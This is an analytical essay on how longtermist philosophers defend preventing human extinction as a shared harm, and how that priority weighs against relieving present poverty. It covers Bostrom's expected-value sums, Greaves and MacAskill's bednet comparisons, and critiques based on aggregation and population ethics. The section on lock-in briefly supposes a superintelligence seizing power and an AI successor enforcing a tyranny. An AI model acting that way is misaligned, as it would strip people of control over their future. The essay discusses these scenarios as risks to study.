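# How longtermist philosophers defend extinction as a harm shared by everyone

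## Bostrom's account of extinction as a loss to all humanity

Longtermism is the view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. Its best-known defenders, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, are philosophers who worked at Oxford. They argue that human extinction would be a loss to humanity as a whole, and that preventing it deserves as much priority as relieving poverty and injustice today, and often more.

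This position is appealing partly because extinction seems to single nobody out. Most disasters are distributive harms, meaning that they fall more heavily on some people or groups than on others. Famines, for example, fall hardest on the poor, and epidemics on people who have no doctor. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so preventing it can seem separate from disputes over who gets what, and everyone can seem to have the same reason to put it first.

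Even if extinction would harm everyone equally, that would not settle how it ranks against harms that fall only on some people. A one-cent tax on every person alive matters far less than the torture of a single prisoner. Ranking extinction requires knowing how large the loss would be, which longtermists usually measure by expected value. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. By this measure, a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 people is worth as much as saving 100 for certain, and a tiny chance of averting an enormous loss can outrank the certain relief of a smaller one. The ranking therefore depends on what humanity would lose and who would bear the loss.

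### What "shared by everyone" can mean

The phrase covers three different claims. The simplest is that everyone alive would die, which is true by definition. The harm would be only roughly equal, however, since a child would lose more years than a ninety-year-old, and a slow collapse would reach some countries long before others. In a catastrophe short of extinction, such as one that kills five billion people out of nine billion, the harm is not equal at all, and it matters very much who dies.

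Protection against extinction also benefits everyone. If one country deflects an asteroid, people in every other country survive too, even if they paid nothing. This helps explain why so few pay for prevention.

Longtermists rely mostly on the claim that extinction would end everything humanity might still become, along with all the lives people might still live. Most of that loss, however, falls on people who will then never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether such people can lose anything. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it or in the alternative to it. People who hold such a view usually add that never coming into existence is not worse for anyone. They therefore count the deaths of eight billion people in full but give no weight to the absence of later generations. On the rival total view, the value of an outcome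 is its sum of wellbeing, so every good life that never happens makes the outcome worse.

One can reject the total view and still think extinction wrong. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), lists four possible reasons: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, so she asks what principles each person could reasonably object to, and she accepts only the last two reasons. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, dispute her premise, shared by the philosopher Johann Frick, that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence. The dispute affects priorities as well as theory, because if only existing people count, extinction is bad in the same way as any other event that kills nearly everyone,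 and not much worse.

### Bostrom's definition and grid

Nick Bostrom gave the claim about the future its standard form, first in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on extinction scenarios, and then with a fuller argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). In the 2013 paper, he defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to permanently destroy most of "its potential for desirable future development."

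Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*. On his view, if our descendants changed themselves so much that biologists would no longer class them with us, this need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. He counts extinction as one of four ways humanity could fail. Humanity could also survive but stagnate permanently. It could reach technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could ever attain) in a badly and irreparably flawed form, for instance if machines without consciousness replaced us. Or it could reach maturity without such flaws but ruin its prospects later.

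In one form of stagnation, progress levels off permanently somewhere above the present standard of living. Nobody has to die, and people alive today might do rather well. Bostrom nonetheless ranks such permanent failures as comparable in seriousness to extinction. The harm he has in mind must therefore be the loss of what intelligent life could have become, rather than the death of everyone now living, and a person might suffer none of that loss.

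Bostrom compares risks on a grid with two axes. Scope measures how many people a risk affects, from one person, through a region and the globe, to "pan-generational", which includes all or almost all future generations. Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. Existential risks are at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Probability is a third dimension. The grid has no axis for how a harm is distributed among the people within its scope, so a disaster that ruins a despised minority and one that strikes at random occupy the same square if they affect equally many people equally badly.

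### Parfit's wars and the sum

To explain why extinction matters so much more than lesser catastrophes, Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit supposed that most people see the larger difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much larger. With eight billion people alive, going from 99% to 100% adds 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion, so the number of deaths can't explain his judgement. He thought extinction so much worse because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild. Civilisation is a few thousand years old, and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

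Parfit was right about how most people compare extinction with a catastrophe that leaves some survivors. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a test of his comparison on a British sample, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. In the control group, 213 people ranked the outcomes as expected, with no catastrophe best, 80% dying second and everyone dying worst. Of these, 23% thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second. The share rose to 50% when the researchers drew attention to the long-term consequences, and to 77% when survival led to a utopia. It was 47% when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, although the corresponding rise in an American sample was smaller and not statistically significant. It seems that people picturing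 extinction think mostly of the victims, and that the lost future has to be pointed out to them.

Bostrom's estimate of that future begins modestly. Suppose that a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose that some project lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², a millionth of it is 10⁻⁸, and

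10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

A reduction in risk too small for anyone to notice is worth, in expectation, a hundred million lives.

Other estimates in the paper are far larger. If future minds run mostly on computers, Bostrom puts the lower bound at 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save an expected 10³⁰ lives. (Bostrom prints a figure equal to 10²⁰, which appears to be a slip, but the factor of ten billion doesn't change the conclusion.) Bostrom suggests that one might therefore rank even the tiniest reduction in existential risk above the certain saving of a billion lives. That inference needs the larger estimates. On the figure of 10¹⁶, the project in the example is worth only 100 million lives, and it would have to reduce the risk ten times as much to equal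 saving a billion.

The sum rests on assumptions that Bostrom states openly and does not defend, describing them as the simplest case of one important class of theories. Lives usually have significant positive value. Two similar lives have twice the value of one. And the value of a life does not depend on when it takes place, or on whether the person already exists. That last assumption decides the dispute with person-affecting views by stipulation. Drop it, count only the eight billion people now alive, and the same reduction in risk is worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million. Eighty lives are well worth saving, but plenty of clinics could compete with that. (Bostrom does mention one way in which existing individuals might have more at stake: after technological maturity, life spans may have no fixed limit.)

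### Maxipok and its limits

Bostrom uses the size of the expected loss to support a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He limits the rule to actions taken out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, so it does not cover how parents should treat their children. He calls it "at best" a prima facie suggestion, because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He adds in a footnote that theories which sum value in this way have unsolved problems with infinite quantities and extremely small chances.

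Maxipok also differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Some existential risk will always remain, so the worst case is always an existential catastrophe. Under maximin, we should therefore do whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near, which Bostrom says would mean partying.

A more serious difficulty is that maxipok ignores every difference among the futures that count as OK. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives a case in which governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by bioterrorism if they form a strong world government. Doing so would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the whole future 5% worse. If a good future has a value of 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, but under maxipok, governments should still form it. One reply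 in a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post on the same theme, was that most lasting changes of this kind would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it might have been, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. That may be true of most such changes, but it isn't true of the 5% case, which ought to worry anybody interested in distribution because authoritarian control rarely burdens everyone equally.

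### Safety as a global public good

Bostrom also gives an economic explanation of why the world does so little about existential risk, and it contains his most exact description of the shared benefit. Safety from extinction is a global public good. Nobody can exclude anyone else from it, and one person can enjoy it without leaving less for others.

If a country with 50 million of the world's eight billion people pays for a programme that makes extinction less likely, its own citizens receive well under 1% of the protection. A government that looks after its own citizens will stop spending when the next unit of safety costs more than it is worth to them, even if that unit is worth a hundred times more to the world. It also has a reason to wait, because if another country pays first, it gets the protection for free. Since all countries reason this way, together they buy less safety than they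 would all like.

A world state would solve that problem by taxing everyone who benefits now. But Bostrom argues that it would still buy too little of the good, because the good is shared across generations and most of the people who benefit are not yet born. He writes that quadrillions of happy people in the future would pay us astronomical sums to be a little more careful if they could.

The half of Bostrom's argument about nations involves only people alive today, but the half about generations treats coming into existence as a benefit, which many person-affecting theorists deny. On their view, people who never exist because we failed them have no complaint. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian minister, restates both halves in a May 2026 lecture, published as the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). He calls the unborn unrepresented stakeholders who cannot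 vote, sue or buy insurance, but he says more clearly than Bostrom that this part of the case arises only if we give moral weight to future generations.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost under $400 billion and assume it would lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, heavily discounted for delay, the benefit is $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. So a large country can justify spending far more than it does now without counting benefits to the unborn. The public-good problem returns with more expensive measures. A programme that cost $1 trillion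 for the same reduction in risk would not be worth it for the United States alone, though it would be for a coalition of countries.

Two of Shulman and Thornley's points bear on equality. To simplify their calculation, they assume that each person runs the same risk of dying in the catastrophe, although a famine after a nuclear war would not kill at random. They also warn that the longtermist argument "overshoots". If the loss of future generations is overwhelming, governments should impose extreme burdens on living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which no democracy would accept.

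In 2002, Bostrom briefly discussed who should bear the burden of safety, which benefits everyone but may fall on a few to provide. Ideally, an international framework would let all people share the burden fairly, but if that proved impossible, states should still try to secure roughly the right amount of safety. In the extreme case of a state that refuses to control a technology capable of destroying the world, he would allow a pre-emptive attack. He suggested that it may be appropriate to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame.

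### Reasons that do not depend on the sum

Bostrom also draws on a view that does not depend on utilitarian addition. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who thinks ethics should start from a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project, or network of projects, that the human race generally shares. Extinction would end this project, so humanity as a whole could lose something without anyone having to count possible people. Adams's view accommodates distributive concerns better than utilitarian addition does, because he includes the hope for a more just society among the project's aims. People who fight injustice are therefore already contributing to the project, though the view does not tell us which part of it should take priority.

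Bostrom also offers three briefer suggestions. Extinction would frustrate many strong preferences that people now have. We may owe it to our ancestors to pass on what they left us. And a majority of the world's population would plausibly favour policies against existential risk after reasonable deliberation, even if future people had no vote.

Survey evidence supports a weak version of that last point. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that 62.7% of an American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Ten or fifteen minutes of training in expected value did not change people's priorities, though this falls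 well short of the deliberation Bostrom had in mind. The results suggest that the public wants more done about extinction but would not put it above poverty.

### Poverty, inequality and genocide in Bostrom's papers

Bostrom says little about distribution in the 2013 paper. He lists poverty and injustice, along with disease, among the things that often mar human life today and that technological and moral progress could partly overcome. He therefore treats them more as reasons to want a long future than as competing claims on our attention. He also includes inequality in a list of unsettled parameters in population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares populations of different sizes and makeups, but he does not say how changing this parameter would alter the sum.

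His remark about charity is sharper. Altruism is too scarce, he writes, to "fritter it away on a plethora of feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". He names no projects, and it would be unfair to read the line as an attack on poverty relief in particular. But he measures efficacy by expected good on the scale of 10¹⁶ lives, and by that standard almost anything done for the present poor is suboptimal unless it also makes extinction less likely. Bostrom makes a similar point in a footnote on the danger that fear of catastrophe might encourage oppressive security policies. He suggests that one remedy would be to hold the total amount of concern roughly constant, and to worry less about smaller risks, such as a terrorist attack or natural disaster that kills a few thousand people, as we worry more about existential ones.

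In economics, "maximin" also refers to John Rawls's principle that, within certain constraints, we should choose the arrangement that does best for the worst-off class. Bostrom notes in footnote 11 that his case against maximin as a rule for facing risk does not necessarily apply to Rawls's principle, and he is right. A follower of Rawls could accept every number in the paper and still ask what the present worst off would have to give up for the sake of the future, particularly as Bostrom thinks a temporary drop in welfare might be well worth accepting for a slightly better long run.

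Bostrom is blunter about scale in his 2002 paper. He lists disasters that include both world wars, smallpox, AIDS and the chemical disaster at Bhopal. He grants that such events are tragic for the people they strike, but calls even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, because he says they did not significantly change the total of human suffering or happiness, or decide the fate of the species. He also classes genocide as a "local terminal" risk and observes that several Indian nations suffered it. Their loss was smaller in scope than extinction, but it was total and permanent, which is what he finds so terrible in extinction.

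Bostrom comes closest to the question of equal harm in footnote 25 of the 2013 paper. In the main text he reasons that if a small genocide is wrong, and a large one no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. In the footnote he adds that omnicide "would at least be impartial", whereas genocide is often racist or nationalist. The remark is a dry aside, but taking it seriously means conceding that singling people out is a wrong beyond the number of deaths, and his sum does not count that wrong. A plague that killed a million people at random and a massacre that killed a million members of one people would subtract the same amount from 10¹⁶ if they left the future equally secure.

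## Greaves and MacAskill on the far future and people in poverty today

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend strong longtermism, the view that what matters most about our actions today is their effect on the far future. They compare efforts to improve the far future with one of the most effective known ways of helping the poor, giving out mosquito nets in places with malaria.

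Greaves and MacAskill's main thesis is axiological, meaning it concerns which options are best and not yet what anyone ought to do. It covers what they regard as the most important decisions people face today: how a society or a donor should spend money when any cause is open to them, and which career a person should choose. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The far future begins about a hundred years from now, and "good" means expected good, given what we know when we choose.

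Greaves and MacAskill made a bolder claim when they first circulated the paper in 2019. According to Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views*, they held in that version that we can often simply ignore short-term effects when deciding what to do. In the 2021 version they claim only that we can find the near-best options by looking first at far-future effects, and they deny that the benefits available in the near future are small in any absolute sense. The definition of strong longtermism is the same in the published chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

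### The benefit-ratio condition

The proof depends on a condition that Greaves and MacAskill call the benefit ratio. It holds when the greatest far-future benefit we can get without net near-future harm is many times the greatest near-future benefit we can get at all. If it is ten times as great, and the greatest near-future benefit is N, then some option without net near-future harm provides at least 10N in the far future. Any option that achieves at least 90% of the greatest possible overall benefit is therefore worth at least 9N. At most N of that can come in the near future, so at least 8N comes in the far future.

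The condition concerns net near-future harm, so it rules out policies that leave people worse off in total over the next hundred years but doesn't restrict who bears the losses. A policy that took a thousand years of healthy life from one village and gave a thousand and one to another would meet this condition.

Greaves and MacAskill also measure benefits and harms against a baseline in which the money is wasted. Against that baseline, a child who dies because a donor chose AI safety over bed nets is not harmed by the choice, since the child would have died anyway. They think other plausible baselines would make little difference, and they are probably right about the ranking of options. But a government that funds safety research by cutting an existing malaria programme takes away something people already have, and if the baseline is that programme continuing, the cut is a near-future harm.

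### Bednets against asteroids, pandemics and AI

Greaves and MacAskill use the distribution of insecticide-treated bednets as a rough upper limit on how much good money can do in the near future. They leave out any long-run effects of the nets. Based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell, distributing the nets saves a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives.

For the far future, Greaves and MacAskill estimate the expected number of future people, including digital minds if these turn out to be conscious. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, which they regard as the least that anyone could reasonably expect. They add two smaller estimates so that the argument does not rest only on tiny chances of enormous populations. The low estimate, 10¹⁸, is what a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the solar system would contribute by itself. The restricted estimate, 10¹⁴, assumes ten billion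 lives a century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, with no space settlement or digital minds.

Multiplying these populations by the reduction in risk that $100 buys gives the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent in value:

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
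| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Further asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets (near future only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the two larger estimates, everything beats bednets. On the restricted estimate only AI safety does, by 4,000 to one, while pandemic work falls just short and asteroid detection falls far short. (NASA's original asteroid survey would have won even there, with 0.05 lives per $100, but NASA has already done that work.)

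The figure for AI has the least evidence behind it, as Greaves and MacAskill more or less acknowledge. They assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, which they consider very cautious because experts tend to say 1–10%. They also assume that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would avert 1% of such catastrophes, but they cite nothing to support this. Together, these assumptions imply that spending reduces the risk by 10⁻⁵ per billion dollars, or 10⁻¹² per $100. Multiplying 10⁻¹² by 10¹⁴ future lives gives 100 lives per $100.

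Bednets would save as many lives per dollar as AI safety if $1 billion averted 0.00025% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%. Greaves and MacAskill also consider a combination even less favorable to AI safety, replacing both the 0.1% and the 1% with 0.001%. AI safety then saves only 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable but grant that the matter is contentious.

The comparison is also about the next hundred dollars, not all the money that now goes to the poor. When Greaves and MacAskill made their calculations, the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending under $30 million a year on it. They are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of world output already went to the best longtermist projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter of the 2025 volume, Greaves and Tarsney likewise separate the minimal view that the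 standard arguments establish from a more expansive one, and they do not decide which is more plausible.

### Priority for the worse off

The calculations so far give a year of good life the same value whoever gets it. Prioritarians think a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, so their view is a natural one for someone who thinks malaria is urgent because it kills the poor. Greaves and MacAskill discuss prioritarianism in one sentence, where they extend to it a point about risk aversion. The point is that people who especially want to avoid bad outcomes have more reason to prevent catastrophes.

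They do not calculate how much extra weight a present life would need, but dividing the estimates gives a rough answer. On the restricted estimate, a life saved from malaria would have to count 4,000 times as much as a future life for bednets to match AI safety. Even if the weight of a benefit rose with the inverse square of its recipient's wellbeing, the malaria victim would have to be about 63 times worse off than the future person. On the main estimate, the victim's life would have to count 40 trillion times as much. Compared with pandemic preparedness on the restricted estimate, however, bednets do better even without extra weight, by 0.025 to 0.02.

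Prioritarianism may not even favour the malaria victim. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind "ex post" prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to wellbeing according to how badly each life actually turns out. In its simplest form, one adds up the weighted wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The first units of wellbeing in a life count the most. Creating a new person adds all of those units, while a child saved by a bed net at the age of three has already had some of them. If both lives go equally well overall, creating the new person therefore counts for slightly more than rescuing the child. A prioritarian who finds this absurd will want to reply that people who never exist are not badly off, because there is nobody to be badly off. But that reply relies on a person-affecting view, which would challenge much more than the weighting.

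### From extinction to lock-in

Greaves and MacAskill concede that on a person-affecting approach, premature extinction is "in itself at worst neutral". The deaths would still count, but preventing extinction would no longer have far-future benefits, so the case for prioritizing protection against asteroids and pandemics over bednets would fail.

Greaves and MacAskill therefore turn to AI, which could affect how well future people live as well as whether there are any. They worry about lock-in, a state of the world that persists indefinitely once entered. An artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that greatly exceeds humans at almost every intellectual task, might seize power. Or an authoritarian government might build one first, use an AI army and police force to make rebellion impossible, and eventually hand control to an AI successor with the ruler's goals. The population could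 be very large under such a regime or in a free society, so preventing the regime would improve future lives without having to add any.

This does not satisfy every person-affecting view. The people living under the tyranny would be different individuals from those who would have lived in freedom, because large policies change who meets whom and which children they have. On "narrow" person-affecting views, nobody can say which future is better. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss such views as implausible for that reason. They rely on "wide" versions, which pair off members of the two populations and compare how well off the two people in each pair are.

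The figure of 100 lives per $100 also needs adjusting, because their 0.1% risk covers both extinction and any AI catastrophe as bad as it. If a tenth of that risk came from lock-in and the rest were given no weight, the figure would fall to 10, which is still 400 times better than bednets.

Turning to lock-in also changes the kind of harm at issue. Extinction would kill everyone, but a lasting dictatorship would benefit its ruler and probably a class of favourites. The version of the argument that fits the widest range of moral views therefore depends on a harm that some people would escape.

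### From what is best to what we ought to do

Many philosophers think we need not always do what is best. Some acts, such as torture, may be wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Philosophers call such prohibitions side-constraints. People may also have personal prerogatives, which allow them to give their own lives and families more weight than an impartial observer would. To get from the best option to the right one, Greaves and MacAskill offer a "stakes-sensitivity argument" with two premises:

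1. If a great deal of good is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are minor by comparison, we ought to choose an option that is close to the best.
2. The most important decisions people face today meet all of these conditions.

So in those decisions we ought to choose a near-best option, and if the axiological thesis is true, that option will be near-best for the far future.

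Greaves and MacAskill keep the first premise modest, so one can accept it and still hold that torture is always wrong, or that parents may always save their own child. To support it, they point out that we expect people in wartime to give up luxuries, and even life with their families. For the second premise, they argue that a donor choosing between charities, or a graduate choosing between development economics and AI safety, gives up fairly little and violates no one's rights. They claim the stakes are high enough on their main and low estimates, but do not insist that they are on the restricted one.

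Charlotte Unruh, in another chapter of the 2025 volume, rejects even this much. She holds that our duty to help others is limited in principle, and that we must help often enough but have no general duty to choose whatever helps most. A forum post, *in defense of stakes sensitivity*, replies that if you could save a drowning person by pressing a button under your finger, it would be indecent to refuse because your chosen cause is music. The post adds that a good person wants to choose well, not merely to fulfill a duty. Unruh's view would also be awkward for advocates of the poor, since it could allow a donor to pass over malaria as well.

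Someone who will die of malaria without a bed net fits neither exception in the first premise. Side-constraints restrict what we may do to people, and prerogatives protect the person choosing. The malaria victim has only a claim to help, which Greaves and MacAskill count as part of the stakes, weighing 0.025 lives against a million. The constraints they invoke against atrocities likewise forbid killing people for the sake of the future but not leaving them to die. They ask whether the good long-run effects of the French Revolution could justify the guillotine, and answer no, because constraints against such acts are nearly absolute and there is almost always another way to achieve a similar good.

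### One strong claim against many weak ones

Some critics argue that adding up benefits to other people cannot outweigh the victim's claim. Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. The station is showing a World Cup match with an hour left, and we can free him before it ends only by interrupting the broadcast. Many people think we ought to free him however many viewers there are. Yet if small pleasures add up, a large enough audience would make leaving him there the better outcome. If they are right, it would be wrong to do what is best, however high the stakes. Mogensen was answering the broader principle about high stakes in the 2019 paper, but the case also works against the narrower premise of 2021, because no side-constraint or prerogative favours freeing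 Jones.

Death in an AI catastrophe is a serious harm, but spending on AI safety gives each future person only a tiny chance of avoiding it. Heikkinen argues that this puts strong longtermism in conflict with any view that restricts aggregation, the adding up of small benefits to many people until they outweigh a large benefit to one. In his first case, which involves no risk, Lisa has $1 million for medical care. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. On views that restrict aggregation, she should save the one patient. Heikkinen thinks strong longtermists would do better to attack such views than to try to accommodate them.

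Mogensen, however, doubts that aggregation is the real issue. If saving one person for certain outweighed any number of small chances of saving someone else, we would have to save one dying patient instead of vaccinating a whole population, even if the vaccine would save millions. He thinks nobody should take that conclusion seriously.

Curran (2025) answers this well in *Longtermism and aggregation*. In her example, a philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or for AI research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but it raises each of the 100 million people's chance of surviving by only one in two million, while the treatment makes each patient's survival nearly certain. Curran compares each of the 100 million to a man who sees a child choking across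 a road. It would be wrong for him not to cross because of the tiny risk of being hit by a car, and she concludes that such small risks should not compete with a near-certain death at all.

One might instead consider the claims of whoever would actually die. If the 100 million people ran independent risks, about 50 more of them would die without the research, and their claims would outweigh those of the ten patients. But the catastrophe will kill either 100 million people or nobody. Arthur is almost certain that no one else would die as a result of his treating the patients, so he cannot tell them that he is letting them die so that 50 others can live.

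Curran's distinction separates AI safety from both vaccination and bednets. Nobody knows which child a particular net will save, but with enough nets we can be confident that some children will live who would otherwise have died. At $4,000 a life, $1 billion saves about 250,000 lives, if the cost per life doesn't rise at that scale. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, the same sum spent on AI safety has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. They are right that cyclists reasonably wear helmets against risks of one in a million, but a cyclist doesn't leave anyone to die by wearing a helmet, as a funder would by choosing AI safety over bednets.

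Restricting aggregation has drawbacks too. Curran admits that judging policies by the claims of whoever ends up dying can mean rejecting policies that improve everybody's prospects. Greaves and MacAskill raise a different objection, which is that a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person, as could someone deciding whether to vote, join a protest or cut their carbon emissions. They think there is clearly a duty to act in at least some of these cases, and that the most natural explanation is the size of the total stakes. But they admit in a footnote that none of the examples involves forgoing a chance to save many identified people, and that this may be a relevant difference. It surely is relevant, because voting usually takes only an hour. A duty to vote therefore shows that tiny chances of helping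 many people can outweigh someone's convenience, but not that they can outweigh someone's life.

### Future people's identities and rights

Mogensen puts more weight on the non-identity problem, which concerns choices that determine who will exist. In one example, Hiroko has an infection that will cause her child to be born blind if she conceives now. If she waits a year, she will have a different child who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers wellbeing and accepts that it would be better to wait. He doubts that Hiroko is obliged to, because it would be permissible for her to have the blind child rather than no child, and to have no child rather than the sighted one. If she may conceive now, the same choice is presumably permissible in any number of similar cases, so the total loss of value can be as large as we like.

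Efforts to improve the far future also change who will live in it. By the same reasoning, making future lives better could do vast good without being obligatory. Hiroko's case has no third person who needs help, and Mogensen notes that adding one could only weaken the obligation.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that the same argument would count against governments' plain duty to act on climate change, since almost all the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, whose identities depend on climate policy. This is a serious objection to Mogensen's view, but it doesn't refute it, because he can say that climate action is much better than inaction and that governments also owe it to people already alive.

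Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, avoids the non-identity problem by arguing that we can wrong future people whoever they turn out to be, if we ignore the claims that any person in their position would have. He thinks they have rights against us now, as "expected persons", but weaker ones than people who already exist. His reason is that being an expected person matters only because being a person does, and that whatever gives something else its value is the more valuable of the two. (Once future people exist, they will be the equals of people alive today.)

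In Floris's main example, a government must choose between limiting the effects climate change will have in two thousand years and providing trivial benefits now. It should choose the climate policy, because the future interests are much weightier. He then replaces the trivial benefits with food for people who have long been unable to meet their basic nutritional needs. He concludes that if the interests on each side are equally weighty, the hungry should come first. He thinks this rules out strong longtermism but leaves room for the milder view that the long-term future is one key priority among others.

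Giving future people weaker rights rules out strong longtermism only if many weak claims cannot add up to outweigh a strong one. If they can, AI safety would still beat bednets on the restricted estimate, by 0.1 to 0.025, even if a future person's right had a thousandth of the force of a present person's. To protect people in poverty, Floris therefore also needs something like Curran's limits on aggregation.

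## Ord and MacAskill on injustice and human survival

Toby Ord and William MacAskill both worked on global poverty before they turned to the far future. In 2009 they launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Each later wrote a book for general readers that discusses injustice much more than Bostrom's papers do.

### Ord's five grounds for concern

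In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) follows Bostrom in counting extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent worldwide tyranny as existential catastrophes. He gives five grounds for concern, based on the present, the future, the past, the virtues of civilisation and humanity's significance in the cosmos. He hopes that people from different moral traditions will reach the same conclusion, although he finds the argument from the future the most inspiring.

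The argument based on the present most plainly concerns harm to people who exist. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter that ended humanity this century would kill more than seven billion people, many of them slowly. Ord thinks these immediate effects already make a strong moral case for preventing extinction, which is why the EA Forum's reference entry on his book *The Precipice* keeps his thesis separate from longtermism.

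The case is strong, but it doesn't clearly place preventing extinction above fighting poverty. Shulman and Thornley considered an American programme that would cost up to $400 billion and cut the risk of a global catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. Even if the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive, the programme would save at most eight million of them in expectation, at $50,000 each. That is cheap by the standards of rich governments, but a bednet charity saves a life for about $4,000. Some measures against extinction may well be cheaper, and nobody could usefully spend $400 billion on bednets. Still, if only present lives count, the two causes are close enough that the choice between them depends on the details of each project.

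Ord's case for putting extinction first depends on the value of future lives. He argues that people matter equally whenever they live, just as they matter equally wherever they live. If his wife fell ill at a conference in Kenya, he would worry as much as if she fell ill at home in Oxford. He also rejects discounting wellbeing because it comes later. At a discount rate of 5% a year, sparing one person a headache a million years from now would be worth more than sparing a billion people agony two million years from now.

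These arguments show that later people matter as much as we do if they live, but not that anything is lost if they never live. Ord finds theories that deny such a loss implausible, and he thinks most of them still imply that we should protect future generations from an unrecoverable collapse. Nearly anything that could cause extinction could also cause such a collapse, so he thinks the choice of theory makes little practical difference. Aird (2021) disagrees in *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics*. Many philosophers believe that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. If life after a collapse would still be worth living, they may see little reason to prevent the collapse for the sake of later generations.

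Ord's appeal to the past rests on what earlier generations left us. He quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, who described society as a partnership among the living, the dead and the unborn. Ord recalls telling his parents that he could never repay them. They answered that children pass such a debt on instead of paying it back. If humanity died out, we would abandon projects that our ancestors began, such as building a just society. Our ancestors did exist, so if the dead can be wronged, extinction would wrong actual people.

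This argument also includes Ord's most direct discussion of harms that some groups have done to others. He mentions persecution, the theft of land and genocide, and suggests that later generations may find ways to make amends, which extinction would make impossible. This is a good point, but the descendants of people who lost their land can ask for it back now, and they may not accept humanity's long potential future as a reason to wait.

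The two remaining grounds involve no victim. Ord thinks humanity shows a lack of prudence, patience and self-discipline by risking its whole future for brief gains. He also notes that we may be the only beings in the universe able to tell right from wrong and act on the difference. Neither ground depends much on harm. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would die early, but Ord would still count the end of humanity as the destruction of its potential.

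### The perspective of humanity

Ord asks readers to consider ethics from "the perspective of humanity", which means treating all generations as a single agent and asking what that agent has reason to do. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. If that million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would now be sixteen, strong enough to get into serious trouble but not yet used to thinking ahead.

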